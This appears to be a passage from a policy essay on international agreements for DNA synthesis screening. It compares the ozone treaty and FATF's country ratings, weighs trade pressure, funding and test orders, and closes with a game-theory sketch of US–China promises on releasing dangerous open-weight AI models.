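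Air measurements couldn't identify the factories responsible, or even the industry. Journalists and campaigners had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, and the authorities closed some illegal plants. EIA (2021), the campaign group behind some of that reporting, says China also sent inspectors to all 16 producers of carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFC-11. China installed equipment at these producers to track production in real time and announced six new testing laboratories.

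In 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, to their level before the rise. Chipperfield and colleagues expect the episode to delay the ozone layer's recovery by at most about a year worldwide and somewhat longer over Antarctica. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, although Chinese inspectors found far less illegal production than the emissions implied. The improvement seems to have lasted for at least one related gas, since *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a successful phase-out.

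The treaty's members have been slow to protect the monitoring that made this possible. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the monitoring network is shrinking. In November, members agreed on a 2027–2029 budget of $695 million for the fund, about half of it unspent money from earlier years. But the Ozone Secretariat reports that they couldn't agree on new monitoring stations, or even on voluntary tools against illegal trade.

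### Rating the law and rating the results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is not based on a treaty. Under its 40 Recommendations, governments should, among other things, require banks to check their customers and report suspicious transactions, which is similar to customer screening by DNA providers. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* counts 205 jurisdictions that have committed to the standards, most of them through regional bodies.

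Experts from other countries review each jurisdiction. FATF's president appoints them, and the country has no say in the choice, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. The reviewers spend about four months checking whether the required laws exist and rate the country on each Recommendation. They then rate it separately on 11 outcomes to assess whether the laws work. A guide from the Isle of Man GSC, the island's gambling regulator, lists four possible ratings for each outcome: high, substantial, moderate and low. A moderate rating means that the country needs major improvements.

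Countries do much better at passing the required laws than at making them work. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put its Recommendations into law, up from 36 percent ten years earlier. But 97 percent had low to moderate ratings for effectiveness, according to the legal news site JD Supra, which gives the figure in a discussion of how poorly private businesses understand and manage the risks. Although most countries had the laws, almost none could show that their businesses applied them well. DNA screening would also depend on checks by private companies.

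FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. The milder one, usually called the grey list, covers countries under increased monitoring that have agreed to fix their problems. For countries on the stricter list, FATF calls on other countries to apply extra checks or, in the worst cases, countermeasures. FATF's *Fourth round ratings* links to the June 2026 versions of both.

Most of the pressure comes from banks and investors, who see a listed country as riskier. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper on 89 emerging and developing countries, that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP after a country is put on the grey list. The true effect could be smaller, because listed countries often have other problems that scare off investors, and no statistical method can fully separate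 the effect of those problems from the effect of listing.

The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that states listed by FATF were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime. But the usual criticism of FATF is that countries change their laws to satisfy reviewers and do nothing more. Napier AI, which sells compliance software, says FATF's own report found a "tick box" approach in many countries.

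Much of the burden has fallen on poorer countries. They need foreign capital more, have fewer officials to answer the reviewers, and can lose banking services when foreign banks decide a small market isn't worth the trouble. FATF partly accepted this criticism in October 2024 and said it would focus its listing process on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and give the least developed countries more time.

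Poorer countries also probably do not enforce the rules worse than rich ones. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman sent more than 7,000 emails to firms in over 180 countries, posing as customers who wanted an untraceable company. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, and some American firms were among the worst. A reviewer who had read only each country's laws could easily have concluded that firms in rich countries complied more often.

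### Who would rate DNA screening

An agreement on DNA screening could use both of FATF's ratings. One would cover whether a country's law applies to every provider, the shortest order it covers, and who can punish violations. The other would cover the law's results, which are easier to test than in banking because testers can place orders and see how providers respond.

Rating a country takes fewer orders than certifying each company in it. If testers placed 60 orders across a country's providers and half got through, they could say with reasonable confidence that the true share getting through was between about 37 and 63 percent, which is precise enough to tell a bad system from a good one. Doing this in all 81 countries with known providers would take 4,860 orders. At an assumed $300 each, the DNA would cost about $1.5 million, and most of the budget would go on staff. In a country with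 only one or two providers, the rating would effectively be a rating of those companies.

An organisation would need governments' permission to run these tests, and no existing one is an obvious choice. NIST is developing the technical skill, but China is unlikely to accept ratings from an American agency. IBBIS, the Swiss foundation behind the Common Mechanism, is more neutral, but it is small and would sometimes judge companies that use its software. A panel of experts from several countries, like FATF's, could borrow staff from NIST and IBBIS.

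The choice of members matters as much as the choice of reviewers. FATF decides by consensus, so powerful members can protect themselves from being listed. Members suspended Russia in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine but did not put it on either list in the next two years. A similar body for DNA screening that included China and the United States would probably never list either of them. It could still publish their test results, and members should have to agree to that when they join.

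### What members could withhold

CFC-producing countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty risked losing customers, ingredients and technology. Countries could use some of the same pressures to promote DNA screening, but several of these would do harm.

Refusing to sell DNA to laboratories in badly rated countries would be the worst option. Their scientists would turn to local providers, including ones that don't screen, and legitimate research would suffer. Members could instead check orders from those countries more closely, as banks do with customers from listed countries, though this would also slow down scientists who have done nothing wrong.

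Withholding machines and chemicals would put more pressure on providers themselves. But clinics use the same supplies to make diagnostic tests, and companies in China already make synthesizers. Such a ban would fall hardest on small countries that can't make their own.

Refusing to buy from providers that don't screen orders is the most sensible measure but, like the American purchasing rules, it wouldn't hurt a company that sells only at home. It also raises Barrett's credibility problem. A ban on Chinese DNA would increase costs for the American companies that use it, so China could reasonably doubt that Washington would keep the ban in place for the sake of screening.

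The exception in Article 4 of the ozone treaty suggests a way to make the threat of a trade ban easier to carry out. Members could keep buying from any company that passes the tests, even if its government has refused to join. American buyers could then keep using Chinese providers that pass, because the ban would apply only to companies that fail. Providers would have a reason to screen orders regardless of what their government decided, and a government that stayed out would have less power to keep them from screening.

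### Who would pay, and who could wait

Helping every producing country enforce a rule would cost less than the ozone fund. RAND's estimate for enforcing an EU mandate is equivalent to about €630,000 a year per member state. At that rate, enforcement in all 81 countries with known DNA providers would cost about €51 million a year, while new contributions to the ozone fund for 2027–2029 average $120 million a year. The €51 million excludes providers' own costs, but a few rich governments or foundations could cover it.

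The hardest part of the budget would be deciding whether China pays or receives money. China counts as a developing country under the ozone treaty and has received money from that treaty's fund, but it also has about a third of the world's companies that make gene-length DNA. Rich countries are unlikely to subsidise those companies, and China is unlikely to pay into a fund it sees as serving an American priority. An agreement could avoid some of this dispute by basing payments on the size of each country's synthesis industry.

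Later deadlines are more dangerous for DNA screening than they were for CFCs. Ozone damage depends on total emissions, so a small country that kept using CFCs for another ten years did little harm. But someone who wants DNA for an attack needs only one provider that doesn't screen. A ten-year delay for a country with three providers would leave three companies that aren't required to screen, and a malicious buyer could find them by reading the treaty. Countries with no providers could safely wait. Helping the others meet a simple standard quickly would be better than giving them a long exemption.

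### Whether anyone would notice a violation

The ozone treaty survived large-scale cheating because the emissions could be detected in the atmosphere. Thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 changed a measurement taken on a mountain in Hawaii. A dangerous DNA order leaves no comparable trace, and if one is filled, the first sign might be an outbreak.

Test orders partly make up for this. They can reveal that a provider doesn't check its orders, and testers know immediately which company it is, whereas the CFC measurements took six years to identify a region. But testers can only test companies they know about, and they can't tell whether a provider has already filled a real attacker's order. Without help from people inside the country, they also can't detect a laboratory with its own synthesizer or a company that treats foreign customers more strictly than local ones.

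An agreement could therefore be fairly good at catching careless providers and governments that don't supervise them. It would be much less likely to catch a government that secretly helped somebody avoid the checks, which is a problem for the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Three kinds of agreement

Most existing proposals are modest. Wheeler and colleagues recall that the working group behind the Common Mechanism also wanted an international body to set norms for screening, and IBBIS is the result. The World Health Organization (WHO) discussed screening in its 2022 guidance on responsible life science. Kato and colleagues, from an African network of synthetic biologists, want a shared minimum for sequence screening, customer checks, records and reports. They argue that it should come with training, technical assistance and shared screening infrastructure, and that it need not require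 identical laws. Zakaria and colleagues suggest the WHO or the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, as a neutral place to negotiate.

Neither of those hosts includes both the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, and China has never been a member of the OECD. FATF includes both, so the two governments can evidently work in the same standards body when they share an interest.

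| | Universal treaty | Agreement among main producers | Standards body with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Every state, if possible | The United States, China, the EU and a few others | A few founders at first; others accept reviews |
| Pressure on outsiders | Trade rules, if members agree on them | Members stop buying unscreened DNA | Public ratings and closer checks on orders |
| How members check | States' reports, perhaps inspections | Test orders in each other's markets | Expert reviews and test orders |
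| Help for poorer states | A fund, with a say in how to spend it | Whatever members volunteer | Training before the first review |
| Main weakness | A few states can stall it | Distrust between the largest members | Laws that exist to satisfy reviewers |

A universal treaty would give poorer states the most influence, and it could create a legal duty to screen, which the weapons treaties leave uncertain. But it would probably take years to negotiate and more to ratify, and the text would have to satisfy governments that have blocked progress on biological weapons since 2001. AI would likely have changed the technical problem by the time the treaty took effect.

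An agreement among producers would need far fewer signatures. The United States, China and the EU have most of the gene-length providers. If all three required screening and refused to buy from companies that failed a common test, they could pass the kind of threshold in Barrett's model. If China stayed out, providers in other countries would still have a large trading partner that would buy from them whether or not they screened. Providers outside these three markets would also be in countries that had no part in writing the agreement.

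A standards body is the most realistic place to start. A few governments could found it without a treaty, begin by reviewing their own providers, and invite others to join once the method had proved fair. Its early ratings would create little pressure beyond embarrassment, because no equivalent of the world's banks would react to a bad one. Purchasing rules could add stronger pressure later. NSTM-6 already specifies which companies American grantees should use, and the US government could accept the body's certificates as proof that a foreign provider screens.

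### What the main governments want

The United States has objected to international control of AI much more strongly than to international work on biosecurity. On September 23, 2025, President Trump proposed an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The administration might accept a voluntary body that tested DNA providers, particularly if its standards were close to NIST's.

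China favours international institutions in principle. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai, and it has long supported binding verification for biological weapons. But it has no known domestic screening rule, and American officials tend to see its proposals as bids for influence. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. An agreement on DNA screening would have a better chance if neither China nor the United States hosted it or supplied its only approved software.

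Many lower-income governments have no position because nobody has asked them to adopt one. The Non-Aligned Movement's concern about holding back developing countries would apply here, and Kato and colleagues point out that requirements that a country lacks the technical or financial means to meet could make participation in biotechnology more unequal. A fund in which poorer states had half the votes, as in the ozone treaty, would address that concern better than a promise of consultation, and would give those states something to lose by leaving.

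### Agreements on AI models

Some proposals for AI already combine trade rules with ratings. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as FATF does, based on how well they regulate AI developers. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export the specialised chips that AI developers need. The threat would be serious for a country that depends on foreign chips, but the United States would have to put certification ahead of its rivalry with China.

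The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which more than 200 prominent people signed, is less specific. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with strong enforcement, and names engineered pandemics among the dangers. That deadline is less than a month away, and no such agreement appears close.

States might find a narrower promise easier to keep than a promise to screen DNA. Each would promise not to let its companies release an open-weight model that could help someone start a pandemic. Suppose a release is worth 3 to the state whose company makes it, and the first release by anyone harms the United States and China by 10 each. If China has already released such a model, the United States does better by releasing one too, ending with −7 instead of −10. If China holds back, the United States does better by holding back, ending with 0 instead of −7.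 China faces the same choice, so each state would keep the promise even without a trade penalty, as long as it expected the other to keep it.

That result depends on both governments believing the harm outweighs the commercial and political gain. If either puts the harm at 2 instead of 10, it will release the model whatever the other does. Shared tests of what models can do in the laboratory could therefore help an agreement more than more talks about principles would.

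Everyone would know at once if a state broke the promise, because a released model is public. But no one could recall the model by then, so the two governments would need to see test results before each release, and companies guard those results closely. The governments would also have to bring in any other country whose developers caught up, since a single release from outside would defeat the agreement's purpose.
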